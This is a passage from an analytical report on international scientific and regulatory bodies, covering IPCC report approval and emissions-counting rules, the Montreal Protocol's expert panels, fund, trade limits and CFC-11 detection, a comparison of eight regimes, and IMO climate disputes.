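A report begins with scoping, in which experts draft an outline and governments approve it. Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors, who work as volunteers. Each working group's bureau, a committee of scientists elected by governments, chooses among the nominees and has to balance expertise, region, gender and previous experience with the IPCC.

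Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. Governments then review the final draft of the summary for policymakers. This process is far more extensive than peer review at a journal. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors, cited more than 14,000 publications and drew about 78,000 comments.

The last step is plenary approval, in which delegates meet with the main authors for a week or more and go through the summary sentence by sentence. Suppose the authors have written that heat waves have become more frequent, mainly because of fossil fuels. A delegate from an oil-exporting country asks them to replace "fossil fuels" with "human activities". They may agree, since their chapter supports both wordings. The delegate then asks them to say that heat waves "may have" become more frequent. The authors refuse, because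 the chapter expresses high confidence. If they can't agree, the plenary may drop the sentence from the summary, but the finding stays in the chapter.

Governments scrutinize the longer parts of the report less closely when they endorse them. They "adopt" the main text of the synthesis section by section, and they "accept" the chapters of a working group's report as a whole, without discussing them line by line. According to IPCC (2024), acceptance means that the chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. After acceptance, apart from small editorial corrections, authors may change a chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing.

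### How much governments change

*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) calls the summary the most widely read and influential part of the IPCC's writing, so governments have good reason to fight over it. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income and cut most of the text on international cooperation. Some middle-income countries feared that the charts would strengthen demands for them to do more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on cooperation, complained publicly about the result. The charts remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

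The 2023 synthesis report drew similar complaints. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the report's message.

These cases don't seem typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts and found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17 to 53 percent in recent assessments. Summaries shrank when a subject was very sensitive and governments failed to agree. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, the authors made most of the changes before the plenary began, in response to written comments. These counts suggest that governments ask for additions more often than they delete findings, but they can't settle whether governments weaken the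 message, because a longer text can still be blander.

The main benefit of having governments approve the summary is that they find it hard to dispute text their own delegates accepted word by word. Letting scientists write the summary alone, as some critics want, would remove this benefit. The General Assembly designed the UN's AI panel differently. Its members are individual experts, and governments do not approve its work line by line.

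### Two disputes over procedure

In November 1995 governments met in Madrid to approve the physical science part of the second assessment. After long resistance from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, they agreed to say in its summary that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Benjamin Santer, lead author of the chapter on the causes of warming, then revised it to answer reviewers' comments and match the summary.

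In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the changes had removed expressions of doubt and corrupted peer review. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, made the same accusation. IPCC officials replied that the rules allowed the revision. They were probably right, since authors had to take account of comments and no rule clearly stopped them doing so after the meeting. The science has also held up, and in 2021 governments approved the statement that human influence on warming is "unequivocal". But because the rules were so loose, an honest revision looked suspicious.

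The IPCC responded by adding procedures. *Procedures* (2022), from the same book as *Origin and Design*, describes how the panel created review editors, who check that a chapter's authors have properly considered review comments and reflected genuine controversies. In 1999 the panel adopted new rules for preparing reports, and by October 2013 it had amended them seven times (IPCC, 2013).

A worse crisis began in late 2009, when someone published stolen emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Critics said the emails showed researchers hiding inconvenient data, but official inquiries found no fraud. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, faced accusations of a conflict of interest because his research institute advised companies. Then a real mistake came to light in the 2007 report, which had said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a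 report by the environmental group WWF and had no support in peer-reviewed research. Some reviewers had questioned the passage, but the date stayed in.

The IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review its procedures. In 2010 the council recommended that review editors use their authority more fully and that the working groups describe uncertainty in the same terms. It also called for a conflict-of-interest policy and an executive committee to make decisions between plenaries. The IPCC carried out many of these recommendations over the next two years. In Kampala in November 2011, it rewrote its rules on reports (IPCC, 2011).

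The IPCC also introduced a formal procedure for correcting errors, so complicated that the panel had to draw decision trees to explain it. Authors must now disclose their interests, but the IPCC keeps the forms confidential. *Procedures* notes that stricter demands might drive away volunteers.

### Reports that treaty bodies requested

Other organizations began to ask the IPCC for advice on particular subjects. ICAO requested a report on aviation and the atmosphere, which the panel completed in 1999. The parties to the climate convention and to the ozone treaty jointly requested one on refrigerants and similar gases, which the panel completed in 2005.

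The best-known request came with the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Small island states had won a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C, but researchers had studied that limit much less than 2°C, so governments invited the IPCC to report on it by 2018. In October 2018 the panel approved the report, which found that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require net carbon dioxide emissions to fall about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach zero around 2050.

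Two months later, at the annual climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" the report. All four belonged to the panel that had approved it. Still, over the next few years many governments adopted targets of net-zero emissions by 2050. Protests and cheaper renewable energy also contributed, but the report probably explains why so many of them chose 2050.

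### How the counting methods became compulsory

A promise to cut emissions means little unless governments agree on how to count them. Nobody can put a meter on every cow, car and rice field, so countries mostly estimate:

*emissions = amount of activity × emissions per unit of activity*

The IPCC's guidelines set out how to estimate greenhouse gas emissions from every part of the economy. For example, if a country has 10 million dairy cows and each releases 100 kg of methane a year, the cows emit 1 million tonnes a year. The guidelines supply default figures for countries without their own measurements and more demanding methods for countries with better data. If the default for a cow is too high, a country that relies on it will overstate its emissions.

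An IPCC task force prepares these guidelines. The panel issued the first set in the mid-1990s, revised it in 1996, and approved a new set in 2006. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) also lists a refinement of the 2006 guidelines, adopted in 2019. The IPCC itself cannot make any government use the guidelines.

The IPCC's methods are binding because the climate treaties adopt them by reference. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in 1997, set emission limits for industrialized countries. Under its Article 5, methods for estimating emissions "shall be those accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" and agreed by the treaty's parties. If a country used other methods, reviewers could have its figures adjusted. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement contains a similar rule that also covers developing countries. Detailed rules that the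 parties agreed in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018 require every party to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines.

Governments kept the power to decide which of the IPCC experts' methods bind them. A new method becomes compulsory only when the treaty's parties agree to use it, and they have so far left the 2019 refinement voluntary. Codex standards, by contrast, can affect WTO members as soon as Codex adopts them.

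### One million tonnes of methane

To add up emissions of different gases, countries convert them into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide (CO2). They multiply the tonnes of each gas by its global warming potential, which measures how much heat a tonne of the gas traps over a fixed period compared with a tonne of CO2. The climate treaties use 100 years. The IPCC has changed methane's global warming potential as scientists have learned more about the gas.

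| IPCC assessment | Methane value | Treaty reports that use it | 1 million tonnes of methane counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | Kyoto, 2008–2012 | 21 million tonnes of CO2 |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | Kyoto, 2013–2020 | 25 million tonnes of CO2 |
| Fifth (2013–2014) | 28 | Paris Agreement | 28 million tonnes of CO2 |

The same methane from the 10 million cows therefore counts for a third more under the Paris rules than it did in Kyoto's first period. The choice of a 100-year period matters even more. Methane breaks down much faster than CO2, so the fifth assessment gives it a value of 84 over 20 years. Scientists can calculate the value for either period, but choosing between them depends on how much weight to give the next two decades, which science can't determine.

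A new value can also affect whether a country meets its target. Suppose a country emits 80 million tonnes of CO2 every year and cuts its methane from 1 million tonnes to half a million. With a value of 21, its total falls from 101 million tonnes to 90.5 million, a cut of 10.4 percent. With a value of 28, it falls from 108 million to 94 million, a cut of 13 percent. If its target was a 12 percent cut, it would miss the target under the old value and meet it under the new one. If a country had cut only CO2, the new value would make its percentage cut smaller.

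Under Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol, a revised value applied only to targets that governments adopted after the revision, so the IPCC could not make an existing target harder or easier.

The Kyoto Protocol also set a penalty for poor emissions accounting. Teams of experts reviewed each industrialized country's inventory, and a compliance committee could suspend a country's right to trade emission allowances. The committee suspended Greece in April 2008 because its system for compiling its inventory had fallen short after the team responsible changed. Greece fixed the system and regained its rights that November. Suspension could harm a country because access to the carbon market was worth money, as is a place in the ITU's frequency register.

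The Paris Agreement covers many more countries but is less strict. Experts still review the reports and recommend corrections, but the committee that oversees compliance must be "non-punitive". Developing countries that lack capacity can also follow looser versions of some rules. The United States missed the April 2025 deadline for its annual inventory under the 1992 convention and faced no penalty.

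### Speed and participation

The IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The gap between them has grown from five years to nine, though the COVID-19 pandemic explains part of the last delay. By the time a report appears, some of the research in it is several years old. A similar panel on biodiversity has a fast-track procedure that the IPCC lacks, according to *Procedures*. The IPCC's special reports partly make up for this, but the report on 1.5°C of warming still took almost three years from request to approval.

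Speed matters less for a question like whether humans are warming the planet, where the answer changes slowly and governments need to trust it, than for the cost of solar panels. That cost fell so fast in the 2010s that published studies were soon out of date.

A faster process could worsen another weakness, the limited influence of poorer countries. Authors from developing countries and former communist states made up 37 percent of those chosen for the fifth assessment and 44 percent for the sixth. For the seventh, about half come from developing countries. At the March 2026 plenary, Panama, India and Saudi Arabia said half was still too little, given the number of countries and people in this group. Balanced author numbers also can't correct the imbalance in the research being assessed, most of which comes from universities in rich countries and is in English.

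The IPCC pays for scientists and officials from developing countries to attend its meetings, but it has little money to train new ones. Its scholarship fund held about 1.7 million Swiss francs in January 2026. The secretariat reported one voluntary contribution of 2,330 francs to the fund from the previous month.

### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

Both problems are now part of a dispute over when the IPCC should finish its next reports. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake, and the next one ends at a climate conference in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports to be ready for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline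 continues* (Basu, 2026).

Governments failed to agree on a timetable at five consecutive sessions from January 2024 to March 2026. In October 2026 they met in Addis Ababa and narrowed the choice to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out these options.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Reducing emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
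| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

India argued that scientists from developing countries could not take part properly on a compressed schedule. It also noted that even the fastest of these timetables would deliver two of the reports too late for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028. Supporters of an early date answer that ministers could still use those reports at the conference. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting, a Pacific island envoy called it a "travesty" for a few countries to delay science that could save lives.

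Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and gas, so it is reasonable to suspect that they want less scientific pressure on the 2028 conference. But small delegations do struggle with overlapping reviews, and Kenya and India don't have the same interest in selling fossil fuels. The poorest countries as a group, though, are asking for the earlier dates, which weakens the claim that poorer countries need more time.

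The quarrel has spread to routine business. In March 2026 governments could not agree on the minutes of their previous three sessions. Saudi Arabia, backed by India, wanted to delete an account of a workshop on climate tipping points from a progress report, arguing that governments had not approved it line by line. The chair, Jim Skea, refused because progress reports are not IPCC products. Some governments also want the panel to require consensus for more of its decisions, which would give governments more control over work that has so far been left to scientists.

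### The American withdrawal and the 2027 budget

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention, as reported in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). Leaving the convention requires a year's formal notice, but the IPCC has no treaty to leave. For UN bodies, the order defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision. The United States had already kept its delegates away from an IPCC session in China in February 2025.

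Any member of the UN or the WMO can belong to the IPCC, so a later president could send delegates back without a new ratification. Individual Americans have also stayed involved. Katherine Calvin still co-chaired the working group on reducing emissions in March 2026, and Ko Barrett was the panel's interim secretary by the autumn.

The lost American money is harder to replace. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and the United States had long been one of its largest donors. In March 2026 the secretariat expected the panel's fund to run out by 2028 unless governments paid more or the panel spent less.

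The timetable dispute then nearly blocked the IPCC's spending. Some governments objected to budget proposals that seemed to assume a particular schedule, so the Addis Ababa session ended without a budget for 2027. Without one, the secretariat could not have paid for meetings of authors or governments, even with funds it already had.

Governments resumed the session online in December. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries did, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. Early on 4 December the panel agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the announcement "misleading"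 because of the difficult conditions, as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Governments again put off choosing a timetable, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned in April that the IPCC could publish all three reports by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. The countries that wanted later dates have therefore probably got them by withholding their agreement, without winning a vote.

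## The ozone panels and a treaty that can tighten its own limits

In 1990 governments agreed that developed countries would stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Both times, scientists had reported that the existing limits were too weak. The 1987 Montreal Protocol allowed governments to make these changes without ratifying them. It ties scientific advice to binding limits much more closely than the Paris Agreement, which lets governments set their own targets regardless of what the IPCC reports.

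The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs are stable and mostly harmless to people who handle them, so companies put them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam and used them to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upward, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments signed a convention in Vienna in March 1985, but it set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

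### Adjustments and amendments

Under Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties must assess their limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. Article 2(9) then lets them tighten the limits on any chemical already in the treaty through an "adjustment". The parties must seek consensus first, but can vote as a last resort. An adjustment then passes with two thirds of the votes, as long as these include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

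An adjustment binds every party, including any that vote against it, normally six months after they receive formal notice. The Montreal Protocol forbids reservations and has no equivalent to filing a difference, which lets an ICAO member opt out of an aviation standard. A government that can't accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty, which takes a year's notice. Every adjustment so far has passed by consensus, but a government has less reason to hold out when it knows it can be outvoted.

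Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The distinction is reasonable because a government that joined in 1989 knew that the limits on five CFCs and three halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) might tighten, but it had not agreed to limits on other chemicals that scientists might become concerned about later.

A meeting in London adopted both adjustments and an amendment on 29 June 1990. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), in the US Marine Mammal Commission's treaty collection. The amendment, which extended the controls to ten more CFCs and two solvents, needed twenty ratifications. It took effect in August 1992, more than seven months behind schedule, and at first bound only a minority of the parties.

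The limits apply to groups of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each one destroys:

*calculated consumption = (production + imports − exports) × ozone-depleting potential*

Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, which has an ozone-depleting potential of 1.0, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a potential of 0.8. Its calculated consumption is 1,400 tonnes, so a 50 percent cut would reduce it to 700 tonnes. The country could give up CFC-113 completely and cut CFC-12 by 300 tonnes, or choose another mix that costs its industry less. The parties can also change the potentials by adjustment.

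### From half to zero

The original *Montreal Protocol* froze CFC use at its 1986 level and then cut it in two steps to half that level, though the parties could cancel the second step by a two-thirds vote. Governments signed it in September 1987, when scientists still disagreed about what was causing the Antarctic ozone losses. Within weeks, measurements from research aircraft pointed strongly to CFCs.

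| Meeting | Assessment behind it | Cuts in CFCs for developed countries, from the 1986 level |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | WMO and NASA, published in 1986 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, June 1990 | Panels' first reports, 1989 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Panels' second reports, 1991 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

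By the London meeting, scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic losses and had measured a decline in ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told delegates that halving production would not save the ozone layer. Many developed countries wanted to end CFCs by 1997. The parties settled on 2000, but wrote into the adjustment that they would review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up.

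In Copenhagen, Robert Watson, who chaired the panels, reported that the damage was significantly worse than it had been in 1990. He also reported that industry's phase-out was running about three years ahead of the London schedule, at much lower cost than the panels had estimated in 1989, and that it was feasible to end CFC use between 1995 and 1997 (UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992)). The parties chose January 1996, with exceptions for uses they agreed were essential, such as asthma inhalers.

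Governments probably took the atmospheric assessments as a reason to act and used the engineering assessments to judge which date industry could meet. But many developed countries were already ahead of the treaty in 1990, so the adjustments partly wrote into law what those countries were doing anyway.

### Engineers on the technology panel

The parties approved four panels in 1989, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. They merged the last two after the London meeting, according to *Assessment Panels* (2004) by the Ozone Secretariat, the small UN office that serves the treaty. The science panel studies the atmosphere, and the effects panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems. The technology and economics panel reports on which substitutes work and what they cost. Governments use these reports but, unlike with the IPCC's summaries,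 do not approve them line by line.

The technology panel and each of its specialist committees have about 20 members. Many members have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals, because judging whether a factory could clean circuit boards without the solvent CFC-113 takes engineering knowledge that atmospheric scientists don't have. Some engineers found that a different soldering process made cleaning unnecessary. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, had stopped using CFC-113 by the early 1990s.

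These engineers also have interests to protect. A company that sells a substitute gains from an early ban on the old chemical, while a company that still needs the old chemical gains from an exemption. The panel reviews requests for these exemptions.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* deals with conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from their employers or governments. Every year they must declare relevant jobs, shares, patents and research funding, including those of their partners. They may withhold commercial secrets, but must then stay out of all discussion of related topics. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest. If a member does have a conflict, three quarters of the other panel members can exclude them from a defined area of work, but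 may still ask them questions.

The secretariat publishes members' declarations of interest, whereas the IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential. Colleagues still police one another, in meetings closed to observers. The strongest protections are probably that the members' employers want different things and that the panel may not recommend policy, which leaves governments to decide which limits to adopt.

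### The fund

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to need many more refrigerators. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got ten extra years to comply, which gave them until 2010 to end CFC use. China and India still stayed out of the treaty. Tolba noted that the two countries held over a third of the world's people.

In London in 1990, rich countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund that pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Britain offered at least $9 million over three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the treaty. One large contributor insisted that the arrangement should not set a precedent for other issues. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

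Developing countries also secured a link between their obligations and the funding. Under Article 5, a developing country can notify the parties that it cannot comply because the funding was inadequate. The parties must discuss the problem at their next meeting, and in the meantime nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country over it.

A committee with equal numbers of members from developing and developed countries runs the fund. By late 1992 it had approved 60 projects meant to eliminate about a fifth of the developing countries' consumption, although many governments were behind on their contributions. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The figure for the previous three years was $965 million.

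### Trade limits and non-compliance

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. From 1990 parties could not import the original CFCs and halons from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-parties. In June 1990 the treaty had only 60 parties, but they accounted for over 90 percent of the world's production and consumption of these chemicals, so a country outside the treaty lost its main suppliers and customers.

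The definition of a non-party makes these rules stronger. A state that has joined the treaty but has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. It can refuse an amendment, but doing so may cut off its trade in whatever the amendment covers. But the parties can exempt a non-party that proves it is obeying the limits, so the rules penalize a country's use of the chemicals more than its failure to join. Every UN member had joined the treaty by 2009.

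Governments report their own production and trade every year, and a committee of ten parties examines those that exceed their limits or fail to report. Under the procedure the parties adopted in full in 1992, the committee normally starts by asking what went wrong and whether help would fix it. The parties can also issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade in the chemicals and to receive money from the fund. Israel, for example, exceeded its 2024 limit for HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to ozone. The committee asked Israel for a plan to return to compliance by the end of March 2026 and invited it to send a representative, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of implementation committee recommendations*.

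Russia was a harder test because it said in 1995 that, after the collapse of the Soviet economy, it could not meet the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. The parties supported financial aid but tied it to progress, and they restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions but stayed in the treaty. Donors paid it to close its CFC plants, which it did at the end of 2000, about five years after the deadline. A stricter response might have pushed Russia out of the treaty and left it with factories that could supply smugglers.

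### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

The treaty has no inspectors, so its committee relies mostly on figures from governments. In 2018 those figures turned out to be badly wrong for CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. All countries were supposed to have stopped making it for such uses by 2010.

Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues measured CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. The gas stays in the air for about fifty years and still leaks from old foam and refrigerators, so researchers could calculate how fast its concentration should fall if nobody made more. After 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before. Montzka's team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, and that someone was probably making the gas again. The difference in concentration between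 the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which meant the source was in the north. Other pollutants arriving at a Hawaiian station at the same time suggested that it was in eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies. Eighteen of them, in ten provinces, said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

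China had earlier accepted $150 million from the fund to shut down its CFC production. Its government now stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the rise. The parties never formally found China in non-compliance. Detection and publicity seem to have been enough, perhaps because China's government gained little from a trade in cheap foam and had an international reputation to protect.

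The tracing worked because there happened to be stations downwind. Rigby's team could explain only about 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, and the stations did not cover most of the world well enough to locate the rest. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed adding stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on matters such as how to run them. They did acknowledge another gap between reported and measured emissions, this time of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and responded by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily.

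Some emissions are a problem even when governments report honestly. The treaty's definition of production leaves out chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that little would escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment showed some CFCs used this way were leaking more than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that such leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. Changing the definition would probably require an amendment, since adjustments cover only the weights and limits.

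### Was ozone an easy case?

Skeptics say other treaties can't copy this one because ozone was an unusually easy problem. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. The same companies were well placed to sell the substitutes. CFCs were also a far smaller part of the world economy than fossil fuels, and the people at high risk of skin cancer included voters in the richest countries. Even Tolba told the Copenhagen meeting that ozone depletion was unique among global environmental problems, because its causes and cures were known and rich countries had agreed to pay.

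But he was speaking in 1992, five years after governments signed the treaty. At the signing, many uses of CFCs had no proven substitute, and DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988. The costs turned out to be well below the 1989 estimates. Companies knew from the limits that a market for substitutes was coming, and the technology panel spread the solutions that worked, so the treaty itself made CFCs easier to replace. The treaty also came late, by Tolba's count fourteen years after scientists identified the problem.

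Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, shows how much substitutes matter. The parties first limited it in 1992 and later set a 2005 deadline for developed countries. The same panels, fund and voting rule applied. But American strawberry and tomato growers said the alternatives didn't work well enough, and the parties allowed the United States to use more than a third as much in 2005 as it had in 1991. It kept receiving exemptions until 2016. The treaty ended most uses of the pesticide on farms, but about ten years later than planned.

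The parties have since extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent over several decades, but does not ban them completely. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). HFCs come from the same industry as CFCs and go into many of the same products, so this success is little evidence of how the system would cope with an industry that had no substitutes to sell.

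## What the eight cases share and where they differ

The table compares how eight international bodies and treaties gained power and how their rules work today.

| Body or treaty (founded) | Main gain in power, and what prompted it | Who writes the rules | When they bind a state | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU radio rules (1865) | 1947: frequency register, to limit interference | Conferences of member states | When it consents, in some cases by silence | Radio secretariat and an expert board | Lost protection for missed deadlines; only criticism for jamming |
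| ICAO (1947) | 1999: mandatory audits, after doubts about weak national regulators | A council of 40 states | Unless it reports a difference | ICAO auditors | Public warnings; other states may restrict flights |
| WHO (1948) | 2005: use of unofficial reports, after SARS | Assembly of all members | Unless it objects in time | WHO staff can question governments, but nobody rules on breaches | The WHO can inform other states; no penalty |
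| Codex (1963) | 1995: weight in trade disputes, from the new WTO | Commission of member governments | Never directly, but WTO law favors states that follow them | Other WTO members, by bringing a case | Possible tariffs on its exports |
| IAEA safeguards (1957) | 1970: checks on all civil nuclear material, from fear of new nuclear powers | IAEA members, then each state by agreement | When its own agreement takes effect | IAEA inspectors | Report to the Security Council |
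| IAEA nuclear safety (1957) | 1994: treaty with general duties, after Chernobyl | IAEA members and treaty parties | General duties on ratification; most detailed standards never | Other governments, by peer review | Criticism, mostly in private |
| IPCC (1988) | 1997: compulsory counting methods, from a treaty limiting emissions | Experts, with governments' approval | When the climate treaties' parties adopt them | Expert reviewers under those treaties | Recommendations; under Kyoto, loss of carbon trading |
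| Ozone treaty (1987) | 1990: faster cuts and a fund, after proof that CFCs destroy ozone | The parties, using expert reports | Tighter limits bind all parties; limits on new chemicals need ratification | A committee of ten parties | Help first, then possible loss of trade rights |

In five of the eight cases, the main gain took more than thirty years, though choosing the dates involves some judgment. For IAEA safeguards, 1997 would be an equally good choice, because the agency's board approved wider inspections that year after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered.

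The power to write binding rules usually came early. From the start, ICAO and the WHO could bind members that did not object, and the ozone treaty allowed later votes to tighten its limits. The powers that ICAO, the WHO and the IAEA gained later were mostly for finding out what governments were doing. Codex and the IPCC still can't bind anyone, and their texts have legal force only because other treaties refer to them.

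### Five explanations for gains in power

Governments sometimes strengthen international bodies after an accident or scandal, but not always. The WHO's members adopted new health regulations less than two years after the SARS outbreak ended. On nuclear safety, however, governments accepted only general duties after Chernobyl, and after Fukushima the United States and Russia opposed even a narrow amendment on reactor design. Codex gained its legal weight without any accident. A disaster probably helps most when a solution is ready. The WHO had already tried out its new powers during SARS, and the IAEA had guidelines on reporting accidents before Chernobyl.

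The technical need for common rules explains the ITU well, because two stations on the same frequency can make each other useless. It doesn't explain IAEA safeguards, which carry the strongest inspection rights in the table, because a reactor runs equally well whether or not anyone counts its fuel. Technical need is also better at explaining why states agree to a rule than why they obey it. Nearly every government accepts the radio rules, but Russia still jams its neighbors' satellite navigation.

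The history of nuclear safeguards fits the idea that international bodies gain powers when leading states back them. Safeguards expanded once both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The WHO's latest amendments fit less well, since they took effect for 184 parties although the United States had rejected them. But the negotiations had begun with an American proposal, and the final text required fairly little of governments. Opposition from leading states seems to predict outcomes better than their support does. The United States could not secure a treaty on nuclear emergencies in the early 1980s despite supporting one, whereas American and Russian opposition was enough to stop the safety amendment.

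The ozone treaty is the best example of offering states benefits in exchange for joining, because China and India joined after rich countries agreed to pay for the switch to other chemicals. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also lists the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear energy as an incentive to take part. That help has surely attracted members, but it gave the agency little leverage over inspections because states could easily get nuclear fuel elsewhere. A benefit is a useful bargaining tool only if states can't easily get it from another source, as with a protected entry in the ITU's frequency register.

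Codex standards and the IPCC's counting methods get most of their force from a link to a stronger legal regime. The ozone treaty became one of the strictest in the table without such a link, because its parties wrote trade limits into the treaty itself. How much force a link provides depends on how well the other regime works. Vetoes in the Security Council weaken the IAEA's reports, and the WTO's stalled appeals weaken Codex standards.

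These explanations also overlap, so it is impossible to tell from eight cases how much each one mattered. The ozone treaty, for example, had new evidence of damage, American support, a fund and trade penalties within three years of being signed.

### Shipping rules and the fight over emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has followed much the same path as ICAO. Its treaties originally took effect only after two thirds of the members had ratified them, which became harder as more countries joined. In 1972 it began using an opt-out rule (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, *From Scoring to Aggregation*, 2017). Since 2016 it has also audited all its members, after about ten years of voluntary audits. Members made the audits mandatory by amending existing shipping treaties under the opt-out rule.

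Two of the explanations fit the IMO well. Ships call at many countries' ports, so their owners need common rules. The grounding of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* off England in 1967 also led members to add pollution to the IMO's tasks.

Climate rules have been much harder to adopt. In April 2025 members approved a draft combining a cleaner-fuel standard with a charge on ships that exceeded emission limits. Part of the revenue would have helped developing countries clean up their shipping. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, and in October governments accepted a Saudi motion to postpone adoption for a year, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

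The opt-out rule helps explain why opponents fought so hard at that stage. Once members adopt a rule, silence counts as acceptance, so the vote on adoption is the best chance to stop it. Opponents have also questioned the IMO's mandate. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations said compulsory payments fell outside the part of the pollution treaty on ships' emissions. If they are right, governments would presumably need a new treaty, which would bind only those that ratified it.

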